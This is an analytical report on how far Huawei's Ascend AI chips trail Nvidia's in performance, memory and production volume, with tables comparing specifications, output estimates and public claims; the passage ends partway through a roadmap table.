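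CANN is likely to improve as more people use it. Huawei has published much of its code and says that outsiders now make up 61% of its developers, with more than 5,200 active each month. Epoch AI describes how this could create a feedback loop, in which Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips push Ascend hardware hard, find its faults and help Huawei fix them. Nvidia built much of its own software lead this way. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can.

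### Whether the system makes up for the chip

Patel and colleagues make the strongest case for Huawei. They judged in 2025 that it was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia and AMD in scale-up systems. China had plenty of electricity, so Huawei could connect more chips and use power-hungry optical links. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* reports that Xu similarly concedes that single Ascend chips are weak but is confident in the systems built from them.

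Nvidia could have built a similar system. In 2022 it announced one that would join 256 H100s, but dropped it because the optical links and extra layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Huawei's willingness to build it reflects good engineering, but also its lack of a faster chip.

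The case for Huawei is correct that electricity adds little to the cost, but large systems also use up high-bandwidth memory, which is much harder for China to get. CloudMatrix has 3,072 stacks of it, or about ten per PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with just over three per PFLOPS in the GB200 rack. Huawei's stacks are an older and slower type, but they came largely from foreign stockpiles that it can't easily replace. Joining more chips together gives one customer a faster machine and may raise the share of peak performance that each chip reaches, but it leaves fewer chips for other customers.

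For a Chinese company that can get a whole CloudMatrix, system engineering therefore offsets most of the weaker chips' disadvantage against the GB200 on 16-bit and eight-bit work, provided the software works well. It offsets much less for China as a whole, because Huawei can build only a limited number of these systems.

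## Converting the gap into years

Officials and executives usually describe the US lead in years. One way to calculate it is to find the older Nvidia chip that Huawei's current chip matches and count the years between their shipping dates. Another is to take today's gap and work out how long Nvidia took to improve by that much.

### Matching chips

Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four years by matching Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Four years is a minimum, because the 950DT has only half the H100's FP8 speed. The best Nvidia chip that the 950DT beats on processing power is the A100 of 2020 (a TPP of 4,992 against the 950DT's 8,000), which puts the upper limit at six years.

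The same chip is less far behind on memory.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Best Nvidia chip it beats | First Nvidia chip that beats it | Lag in 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (TPP) | 8,000 | A100: 4,992, 2020 | H100: 15,832, 2022 | 4–6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | H100: 3.35, 2022 | H200: 4.8, 2024 | 2–4 |
| Memory capacity as announced (GB) | 144 | H200: 141, 2024 | B200: 192, 2024 | 2 |
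| Memory capacity as listed (GB) | 96 | H100, larger version: 94, 2023 | H200: 141, 2024 | 2–3 |

These ranges narrow if we assume that Nvidia improved at a steady percentage rate from one chip to the next. On a logarithmic scale, a TPP of 8,000 is about 40% of the way from the A100 to the H100, which puts Huawei about five years behind. Huawei's memory bandwidth is halfway between the H100's and the H200's, which implies a lag of about three years. A customer training models would therefore notice a longer lag than one generating text for a few users at a time.

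The case for exactly four years is stronger if the customer's model runs well at FP4. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so it runs such a model at its FP8 speed of 1,979 TFLOPS. Huawei's 950DT reaches 2,000 TFLOPS at FP4. For that customer, the two chips do about the same amount of arithmetic per second, even though the 950DT has half the TPP.

The estimated lag also depends on which Huawei chip is used. The 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,700, not far below the H100's. Interpolating in the same way gives a lag of a little over three years. Huawei's lag on this measure grew by almost two years when the 950 replaced the 910C, though only one year had passed. But TSMC made much of the 910C's logic, so the shorter lag partly reflects Taiwanese manufacturing.

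Both dates should be shipping dates. Nvidia announced the H200 in 2023 but shipped it in 2024, so using the announcement date would add a year to Huawei's lag on memory capacity. Shipping dates still leave some room for choice. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same logic, but the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, more than half a year before the first 950DT cluster began operating. This method can therefore estimate the lag only to about the nearest year.

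### Using growth rates

The second method assumes that the leader's chips improve at a steady rate, doubling every $D$ years. A rival that is $L$ years behind ships today what the leader shipped $L$ years ago. The leader has doubled its performance $L/D$ times since then, so the gap $G$ between them is $2^{L/D}$. Rearranging gives

$$L = D \times \log_2 G$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings in the gap. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of the Ascend 950, a gap of 2.75 doublings. The rival's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula because the formula measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level.

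The estimated lead in years depends heavily on the doubling time. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years. FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years when only the best GPU of each year was counted. This last rate is better for comparing flagships because the full set includes many cheaper cards.

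Earlier studies by Epoch AI found that FP16 performance grew only 36% a year, doubling every 2.25 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of data. Epoch AI covered 170 devices of many kinds and analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units, so its trend leaves out the jump in speed when Nvidia introduced tensor cores.

The table applies these rates to several gaps. The bandwidth rows use bandwidth doubling times of 3.41 years for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and 2.68 years for the best of each year.

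| Comparison with the Ascend 950DT | Gap | Years, at the rate for all GPUs | Years, at the rate for the best GPUs | Years, at 36% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, FP4 | 6.75 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| B300, FP8 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| B300, bandwidth | 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | – |
| Rubin, bandwidth as first announced (22 TB/s) | 5.5 | 8.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Rubin, bandwidth as later reduced (19.2 TB/s) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | – |

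The 36% rate is too slow for this purpose. Counting back 6.2 years from the B300, a 2025 chip, leads to 2019, when Nvidia's best chip was the V100S, with 130 TFLOPS at FP16. Huawei's Ascend 950 probably reaches about 500, so Nvidia must have passed that level well after 2019. Epoch AI's rate may describe AI hardware in general well, but Nvidia's flagships improved faster.

Using Huang's law, which compares performance across different numerical precisions, leads to the opposite error. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it implies a doubling every 0.8 years, and at that rate a 6.75-fold gap would amount to only 2.2 years.

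### Keeping the precision and the dates straight

The familiar result of 3.9 years has a subtler flaw, because it comes from applying an FP16 growth rate to an FP4 gap. The B300's extra FP4 circuits widen the gap from a factor of 5 at FP8 to 6.75 at FP4, and the formula treats this one-off addition as seven months of ordinary progress. The mismatch wouldn't matter if every chip's speed doubled each time the number of bits halved, because the gap between two chips would then be the same at every precision.

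Repeating the calculation at FP8 gives a lead of 3.3 years, or 3.1 at the best-GPU rate. The FP16 growth rate is a reasonable guide to FP8, since most chips have run twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16. Nobody can measure a long-run growth rate for FP4, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported it only since 2024. Rubin's lead over the 950 is about 17-fold at both FP8 and FP4, because both chips run twice as fast at FP4 as at FP8.

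The formula also counts back from the date of the leader's chip. The B300 came out in 2025 and the 950DT in late 2026. If Nvidia reached the 950DT's level 3.3 years before the B300, it did so in about 2022, more than four years before Huawei. Every B300 figure in the table therefore needs about a year added. Rubin and the 950DT reached customers at about the same time, so the Rubin figures need no correction.

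With the right precision and dates, the formula gives a gap of a little over four years using the B300 and between five and six years using Rubin. Both results fall within the range of four to six years found by matching chips.

The formula works less well for bandwidth. Using the B300 and adding a year gives about four years, at the top of the range from matching. Using Rubin gives more than six years with either of its bandwidth figures, which can't be right, because Nvidia's best chip in 2020 had a bandwidth of about 2 TB/s, half of what Huawei offers now. The estimate is too high because Rubin more than doubled Nvidia's bandwidth in a single step, and the formula treats that step as several years of growth at the slower average rate.

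Matching is therefore the better method when there is an older chip to match. It needs no growth rate, and anyone can check it against two datasheets. The formula is mainly useful for checking the result, or for chips that don't exist yet. Huawei's lag in late 2026 is about five years for processing power by both methods, and about three for memory bandwidth by matching. Epoch AI's estimate of four years is a fair compromise for a buyer who needs both, but it is on the low side for processing power alone.

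### Why the gap can widen while the lag stays the same

For a given lag in years, the performance gap depends on how much the leader improved over that time. A four-year lag produces a sevenfold gap if Nvidia doubles its chips' performance every 1.43 years, and a 16-fold gap if it doubles it every year. If Nvidia's pace of improvement increases, the performance gap can therefore widen even when a rival stays the same number of years behind.

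Nvidia's actual progress has been uneven, so the performance gap can change suddenly even when the lag in years does not. If Huawei copied Nvidia's history at FP8 exactly four years late, it would ship its equivalent of the H100, at 2 PFLOPS, in autumn 2026. Nvidia's best chip until then was the B300, at 5 PFLOPS, so the gap would be 2.5 times. Once Rubin shipped, at about 17 PFLOPS, the gap would grow to 8.5 times, though Huawei would still be four years behind.

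Epoch AI can therefore predict both a gap of 17.5 and a steady lag. It expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That is again a lag of four years, regardless of which chips Nvidia sells in 2028.

McGuire, on the other hand, describes Huawei as falling further behind because the gap in TPP will grow from a factor of five to a factor of 17. The ratio is growing, but that alone doesn't show that Huawei is falling further behind in years. Even a steady lag shouldn't reassure Huawei's customers, who have to compete with companies using chips many times as fast.

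### What people have claimed

The best-known public estimates date from mid-2025, and most put the gap at much less than four years. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s CEO Confirms Huawei’s “CloudMatrix” AI Cluster Now Competes With Grace Blackwell*. This was generous to Huawei, whose 910C had, on paper, 80% of the H200's processing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. Huang also had a commercial reason to make Huawei sound strong. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Warns That Chinese AI Rivals Are Now ‘Formidable’* (2025) reports that Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales because of the export limits.

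On 10 June, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that the company's chips "lag behind the United States by one generation", as translated in ABS-CBN's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025). He also said that the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements, but that stacking and packaging could help Chinese chips keep up. The interview appeared during US-China trade talks in London (Lim, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, 2025). GIXtools' *Huawei says it trails its US rivals in chips* suggests that the company wanted to lower expectations to avoid further restrictions.

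Two days later, Huang also told CNBC that American technology was a generation ahead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang*. He warned that the lead was at risk because Huawei could supply China, and then other countries, if the US stayed out of China.

It is unclear how long "a generation" of chips lasts. Nvidia introduced its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell designs in 2020, 2022 and 2024, which suggests two years. Yet a chip can be one generation behind and three years behind. In June 2025 an analyst at the research firm Gartner, quoted by GIXtools, considered the 910C roughly equal to the H100. The H100 belongs to Hopper, the generation immediately before Blackwell, but it had been shipping since 2022. The term is imprecise enough that Huang and Ren can agree on it despite having different reasons to speak.

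In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Bloomberg Television that China was at most two years behind in chip design, The Japan Times reported. On 20 June, he put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). He supported keeping leading-edge chips from China but wanted American companies to sell freely almost everywhere else, and a small US lead made the case for those sales more urgent.

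Claims about design alone are hard to test because a chip's performance also depends on the factory and the memory. The South Korean startup Rebellions provides a partial test because it has access to Samsung's factories. It matched the H100's FP8 speed three years after Nvidia, and Huawei, a much larger company, might have done so sooner with the same access. A two-year gap is therefore possible for design alone, but it is too short for the chips Huawei was selling.

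Huang went further in September 2025, dismissing estimates of two or three years by saying "They're nanoseconds behind us." Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* treats this as a remark about Chinese AI in general. TMTPost's *China's Chip Industry Only 'A Few Nanoseconds' Behind U.S., Says Nvidia CEO* (2025) applies it to chip manufacturing and adds that Huang wanted the US to ease its export limits. The remark isn't a usable estimate in either case, and it is least plausible for manufacturing. McGuire noted in December 2025 that SMIC was still making 7 nm chips, while Nvidia's last chip on a 7 nm process was the A100 of 2020. This implies a lag of about five years, although according to Epoch AI, SMIC's newest process has since reached the density of a 5–6 nm one.

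McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, also expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. The H200 has the same processing power as the 2022 H100, so this too implies a lag of about five years in processing power. The H200's memory bandwidth was new in 2024, so the implied lag in bandwidth is a little over three years.

eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Huang was saying Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. His remark is about which chips Chinese customers can get, and Huawei could dominate that market without improving its chips. The White House's later figure of 18 months is likewise about the difference between what American and Chinese customers may buy, not how far Huawei is behind.

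| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it concerns | Speaker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang, Nvidia | Comparable to an H200 | Chip performance | Wants to sell in China |
| 10 June 2025 | Ren, Huawei | One generation behind | Chip performance | May want to avoid more sanctions |
| 12 June 2025 | Huang | One generation ahead | Technology in general | Wants to sell in China |
| June 2025 | Sacks, White House | At most two years | Design | Wants US chips to dominate outside China |
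| 20 June 2025 | Sacks | 1.5–2 years | Nvidia against Huawei, measure not stated | As above |
| September 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | Manufacturing or AI in general | Wants export limits eased |
| December 2025 | McGuire | About five years (implied) | Processing power; manufacturing | Wants controls kept |
| May 2026 | Huang | China "largely conceded" | Availability | Blames export limits |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Three to four years, until at least 2030 | Chip performance | Research group; says controls slow Huawei |
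| September 2026 | Somala and Bye | Around four years, until 2030 | Chip performance and total output | As above |

Some of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures is a real change, because they describe different chips. The people who spoke in June 2025 were judging the 910C, which trailed Nvidia by about three years according to its published specifications. Epoch AI was judging the 950, which is further behind in arithmetic. Quoting Sacks and Epoch AI side by side without noting this makes the experts look more divided than they were. But even for the 910C, a lag of 18 months to two years is shorter than the specifications suggest.

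## Counting how many chips each side makes

Huawei's stated strategy, as McGuire describes it, is to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Whether that can work depends on total computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Companies make several models at once, so an analyst has to multiply separately for each model and add up the results:

$$\text{total in H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{s_i}{s_{\text{H100}}}$$

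Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of model $i$, $s_i$ is that model's peak dense speed at eight bits, and $s_{\text{H100}}$ is the H100's speed of 1,979 TFLOPS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses eight-bit speeds because AI companies now widely use eight-bit formats for both training and inference. The unit does not account for memory, networking or software, and it probably overstates Huawei's real output because Huawei's software is weaker.

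Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with that of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, and its average chip would have 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's, so its total computing power would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, which Somala and Bye round to 1/25.

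The performance figure has to describe the average chip, not the best one. Using Rubin's 17.5-fold lead over the Ascend 950 would make Nvidia's total look nearly 70 times Huawei's, but most of the chips Nvidia made in 2026 were older models. Counting chips without weighting them by performance understates the US lead. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, or about 13% of the world market, but their share of computing power is much smaller.

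### Building the 2026 count from memory

Huawei doesn't publish its production figures. Epoch AI estimates them from the memory supply, assuming that Huawei will run out of memory before anything else.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
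| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The assumption about memory looks sound, because SMIC probably has enough capacity to make the logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer fits about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If Huawei got 20,000 wafers a month and only 20% of the dies worked, the yield TrendForce reports for SMIC's newest process, it would still have enough dies for 3.4 million two-die chips a year.

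The figure for the 950PR comes from Huawei's plans. RTHK (2026) reported in March, citing two insiders, that Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 that year, with mass production starting in April and full shipments in the second half. Epoch AI gives a slightly earlier start, in the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. The schedule was tight because, at that pace, only wafers started by the end of April would become finished chips in 2026.

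The 910C figure depends on China's stockpile of foreign HBM, which began at about 13 million 16 GB stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that one chip in five fails during packaging, so each working 910C uses ten. The 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have taken 6.1 million stacks. Another 300,000 of the older 910B, which has half as much memory, would have taken 1.5 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it believes that smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

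Huawei can't use the leftover stacks in the 950DT, which needs newer, faster memory in 24 GB stacks. Most of that memory has to come from CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's much smaller output. It also assumes a memory wafer takes five months to end up in a finished chip, so CXMT's expansion in late 2026 comes too late to affect that year's total.

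Huawei could produce very little computing power with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and that Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. Huawei narrows the gap to about 26 times with foreign HBM and the 950PR. Its stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026, so the 910C, which uses that memory, can't contribute for long.

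### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates Huawei's share of Nvidia's output.

| Change | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Huawei ships half the planned 950PRs | 690,000 | 3.0% |
| Huawei received 70% of the HBM stockpile, not 80% | 780,000 | 3.4% |
| Huawei makes no 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 760,000 | 3.3% |
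| Chinese HBM supports four times as many 950DTs | 1,240,000 | 5.4% |
| Huawei had no smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 720,000 | 3.1% |
| Nvidia makes 500,000 Rubins, not 1.3 million | 880,000 | 4.9% |

Smuggled memory is the least certain input. Epoch AI calls its figure highly speculative and treats it as a scenario. Smuggled memory accounts for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips, counting the 910Cs it indirectly made possible.

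The timing of Chinese HBM could matter more. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year. Together with the five-month delay, this cuts the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Some reduction is clearly right, and even 240,000 may be too many, because CXMT reportedly had not begun limited production of HBM3E as of late October. Huawei could have used slower Chinese HBM in the meantime, but there is little evidence of how much existed.

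Most of the debate concerns Huawei's figures, but the estimate for Nvidia also deserves scrutiny. At FP8, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin as 8.6. If Nvidia made only these two chips, about 1.3 million of its 5.9 million chips would have to be Rubins for the total to equal 23 million H100s. That number of Rubins looks high, since Rubin's revenue in the quarter to October implies fewer than 300,000 GPUs if a rack sells for $5 million or more. If 500,000 of the year's chips were Rubins, Nvidia's total would equal about 18 million H100s.

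Using TPP instead would bring Nvidia's total back to 23 million, even with 500,000 Rubins, because a B300's TPP is 3.4 times an H100's. Epoch AI says in its main text that its conversion uses TPP, but says in a note that it uses FP8 speed. The choice makes no difference for Huawei's chips, but it changes Nvidia's total more than uncertainty about the 950DT changes Huawei's. A range of 3–6% reasonably summarizes the uncertainty in the share, and 6% is also the highest share that Epoch AI's confidence intervals allow.

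### How the 2025 estimates turned out

Estimates of Huawei's chip production have been badly wrong before, and those for 2025 differed by a factor of four. McGuire collected several of them in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds others.

| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | All Chinese AI chips, according to McGuire |
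| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished Huawei chips, limited by HBM |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | The 910C only |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 700,000 | Equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | About 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |
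| IDC, a market research firm | 812,000 | Huawei's shipments in China |

McGuire used 400,000 chips as a central case and 800,000 as a "very aggressive" one. The higher figure was double the highest public estimates McGuire had found. It now looks right as a chip count, but the aggressive case was too high on computing power because McGuire assumed that all 800,000 were 910Cs, equivalent to about 640,000 H100s. Epoch AI's mix includes weaker 910Bs and totals 530,000 H100-equivalents.

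The later figures agree closely, but they aren't all independent. Epoch AI based its number of 910Cs on SemiAnalysis's estimate, which it trusted as the most detailed. IDC's figure, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), is better confirmation because it comes from a separate count of shipments.

Some early estimates were low because they left out some chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, its estimate of 200,000 could have been a reasonable measure of China's manufacturing, but it was misleading about how many chips Huawei could sell. Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 left out the 910B.

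Confusing dies with chips can cause a similar error. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg article in Gulf News, reports that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 910Cs. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's current estimate for that year.

Other forecasters probably underestimated Huawei's HBM stockpile. For its lower figure, SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies but would lack memory for most of them. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs would need about 7 million HBM stacks, well within the 10.4 million that Huawei supposedly had. The accuracy of a forecast based on a shortage depends on its estimate of existing stocks, which companies have good reasons to hide.

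Despite these errors, Huawei's output stayed small relative to Nvidia's because it started so low. By McGuire's figures, 800,000 910Cs amounted to about 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produced in 2025. The Commerce Department's 200,000 would have been a little over 1%. To reach half of Nvidia's output, Huawei would have needed about 8 million 910Cs, ten times the aggressive case. The claim that China can make only 200,000 chips was therefore wrong by a factor of four, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion that Huawei makes a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

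For 2026, McGuire projected that Huawei would make 1 million chips in the central case and 2 million in the aggressive case. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between them. Even the aggressive case gave Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's output, partly because McGuire also expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips.

### Shipments so far in 2026

The best recent evidence is an IDC report on the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators, up from somewhat more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). To reach the target of 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 1.6 times as many as in the first. That is demanding but within reach, as IDC's 2025 figures imply that shipments in the second half of that year were at most 1.7 times those in the first. In September, Huawei admitted that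 supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

According to Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be only $8,000 per chip at that volume. By comparison, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon received about $8,500 per chip in 2025 for the Siyuan 590, which has half the computing power of an Ascend 950. Huawei may be charging a low price for the 950PR, which has cheaper memory. If not, $12 billion would suggest fewer than 1.5 million chips.

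Nvidia still led the Chinese market in the first half, with a 34% share to Huawei's 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). It shipped 678,000 accelerators there, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend sales in China are ahead of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both could be true if Huawei overtook Nvidia after June. Huang's earlier statement that Nvidia's share in China was zero is much harder to reconcile with IDC's count. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it included, so its figures can't show how much computing power China bought.

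### Counting bandwidth and other designers

Huawei does better against Nvidia when output is measured in memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the 240,000 chips Huawei will make with Chinese HBM in 2026 will have 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's output that year. Their share for arithmetic is about 0.5%. The 3.8% figure for arithmetic includes other Huawei chips, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.4%.

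The same method can cover all 1.5 million chips. The H100 has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, so a 950PR counts as 0.48 H100s, a 910C as 0.96 and a 950DT as 1.19. The total is about 1.15 million H100 equivalents, or 5.6% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia made only 500,000 Rubins, the share would be about 7%. The old 910Cs contribute more bandwidth in total than either version of the 950, so Huawei will lose much of its bandwidth when the stockpile is gone.

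Including Chinese designers other than Huawei raises the chip count more than it raises computing power. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators shipped in China in 2025, about twice Huawei's total. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 116,000 each. Cambricon's annual report supports IDC's figure for the company, listing 117,436 chips sold. Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of those to the Siyuan 590 and counts each 590 as 0.26 H100s, though published specifications for the chip vary.

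In the first half of 2026, four companies (T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) had 19% of a market of about 2 million chips. AMD and smaller Chinese designers shared another 19%, in unknown proportions. At that pace, Chinese designers other than Huawei would ship between 760,000 and 1.5 million chips in the year. If each chip matched a Siyuan 590 in computing power, they would add 200,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, raising China's total to about 5% of Nvidia's. Newer chips such as T-Head's M890 could raise that total further.

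These companies' sales also raise a doubt about how the HBM stockpile was divided. The companies shipped about 840,000 chips in 2025. If each chip had 80 GB of stockpiled HBM, as much memory as a Siyuan 590, they would have needed 4.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, which leaves only 2.6 million stacks for everyone else. Many of the chips probably used other memory, but Huawei may also have received less than 80% of the stockpile.

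Including more American companies lowers the Chinese share again. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |

Google, AMD and Amazon together added 48% to Nvidia's total. Huawei's output was 4.5% of Nvidia's but 3.0% of the four American companies' combined output. If the proportions were the same in 2026, the American total would be about 34 million. Huawei's output would equal 2.6% of that, and all Chinese designers' output would equal 3–4%. The 3–4% range is the better comparison between the two countries, because comparing all of China with Nvidia alone leaves out about a third of American output.

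Counts of American chips have sizeable errors too. Epoch AI estimates AMD's and Google's numbers by dividing spending on their chips by estimated prices. For Amazon, it first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based mainly on the size of known data centres. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

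## Forecasting how long the lead will last

The simplest forecast extrapolates the trend in past gaps, which in July 2025 suggested that China would catch up. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by 2025, based on Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C at 16-bit precision. That is a fall of about 16% a year, which would have narrowed the gap to about 2.4 times by the end of 2026 and closed it around the end of 2031. Blablová and Rahman didn't make that forecast. They expected China to stay at least a generation behind, and the gap did then widen.

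### Why the gap stopped shrinking

A line from ten to three doesn't show that Huawei did most of its catching up in a single step in 2019, when it launched the first Ascend 910, also known as the 910A. The specifications that Blablová and Rahman list for individual chips show Huawei losing ground after that. The last row of the table adds the 950DT's 16-bit speed, which comes from *Ascend 910*.

| Year | Western chip (16-bit TFLOPS) | Huawei chip (16-bit TFLOPS) | Ratio |
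|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | V100: 125 | 910A: 256 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | A100: 312 | 910A: 256 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | 910B: 376 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | 910C: 752 | 3.0 |
| 2026, before Rubin | B300: 2,500 | 950DT: 547 | 4.6 |

Access to TSMC explains much of this pattern. TSMC made the 910A's logic on a newer process than the V100's. In 2022 the Chinese designer Biren announced the BR100, a chip whose specifications slightly beat the H100's, but export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept it off the market. When Huawei had to rely on SMIC for the 950, it used smaller dies and the chip's 16-bit speed fell. Meanwhile, Nvidia added FP4 circuits, which a 16-bit comparison leaves out, and then released Rubin.

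Extrapolating memory bandwidth worked no better. Blablová and Rahman found that bandwidth had grown by 24% a year on Chinese chips and 13% on others, and suggested that parity could come as soon as the next generation, which doesn't follow from their own numbers. The B200 had 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, and at those rates the gap would take about ten years to close. They did warn that export controls on HBM could hinder China's progress. The gap has since widened, and Rubin now has 4.8 times the bandwidth of the 950DT.

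A better forecast starts with the chips each company plans to build and then checks whether its suppliers can deliver them.

### The two roadmaps

In September 2025 Huawei promised an Ascend 960 for late 2027 and a 970 for late 2028, each twice as fast as the chip before. Epoch AI's detailed forecast uses that schedule. On 17 September 2026 Huawei announced a faster schedule and split the 960 into two chips. The 960DT, for decode and training, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned. The 960PR, for prefill, should follow in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029, according to 财经网.

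ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which draws on the technology site The Register, gives the fullest set of specifications. For Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next chip, the table shows Epoch AI's central estimates, with Epoch's ranges in brackets, and relies on the assumption that FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4.

| Chip | Due | FP8 (PFLOPS) | Dense FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
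|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Shipping | about 17 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027–2028 | about 19 | 38 (35–70) | 256 (192–1,000) | 31 (22–41) |
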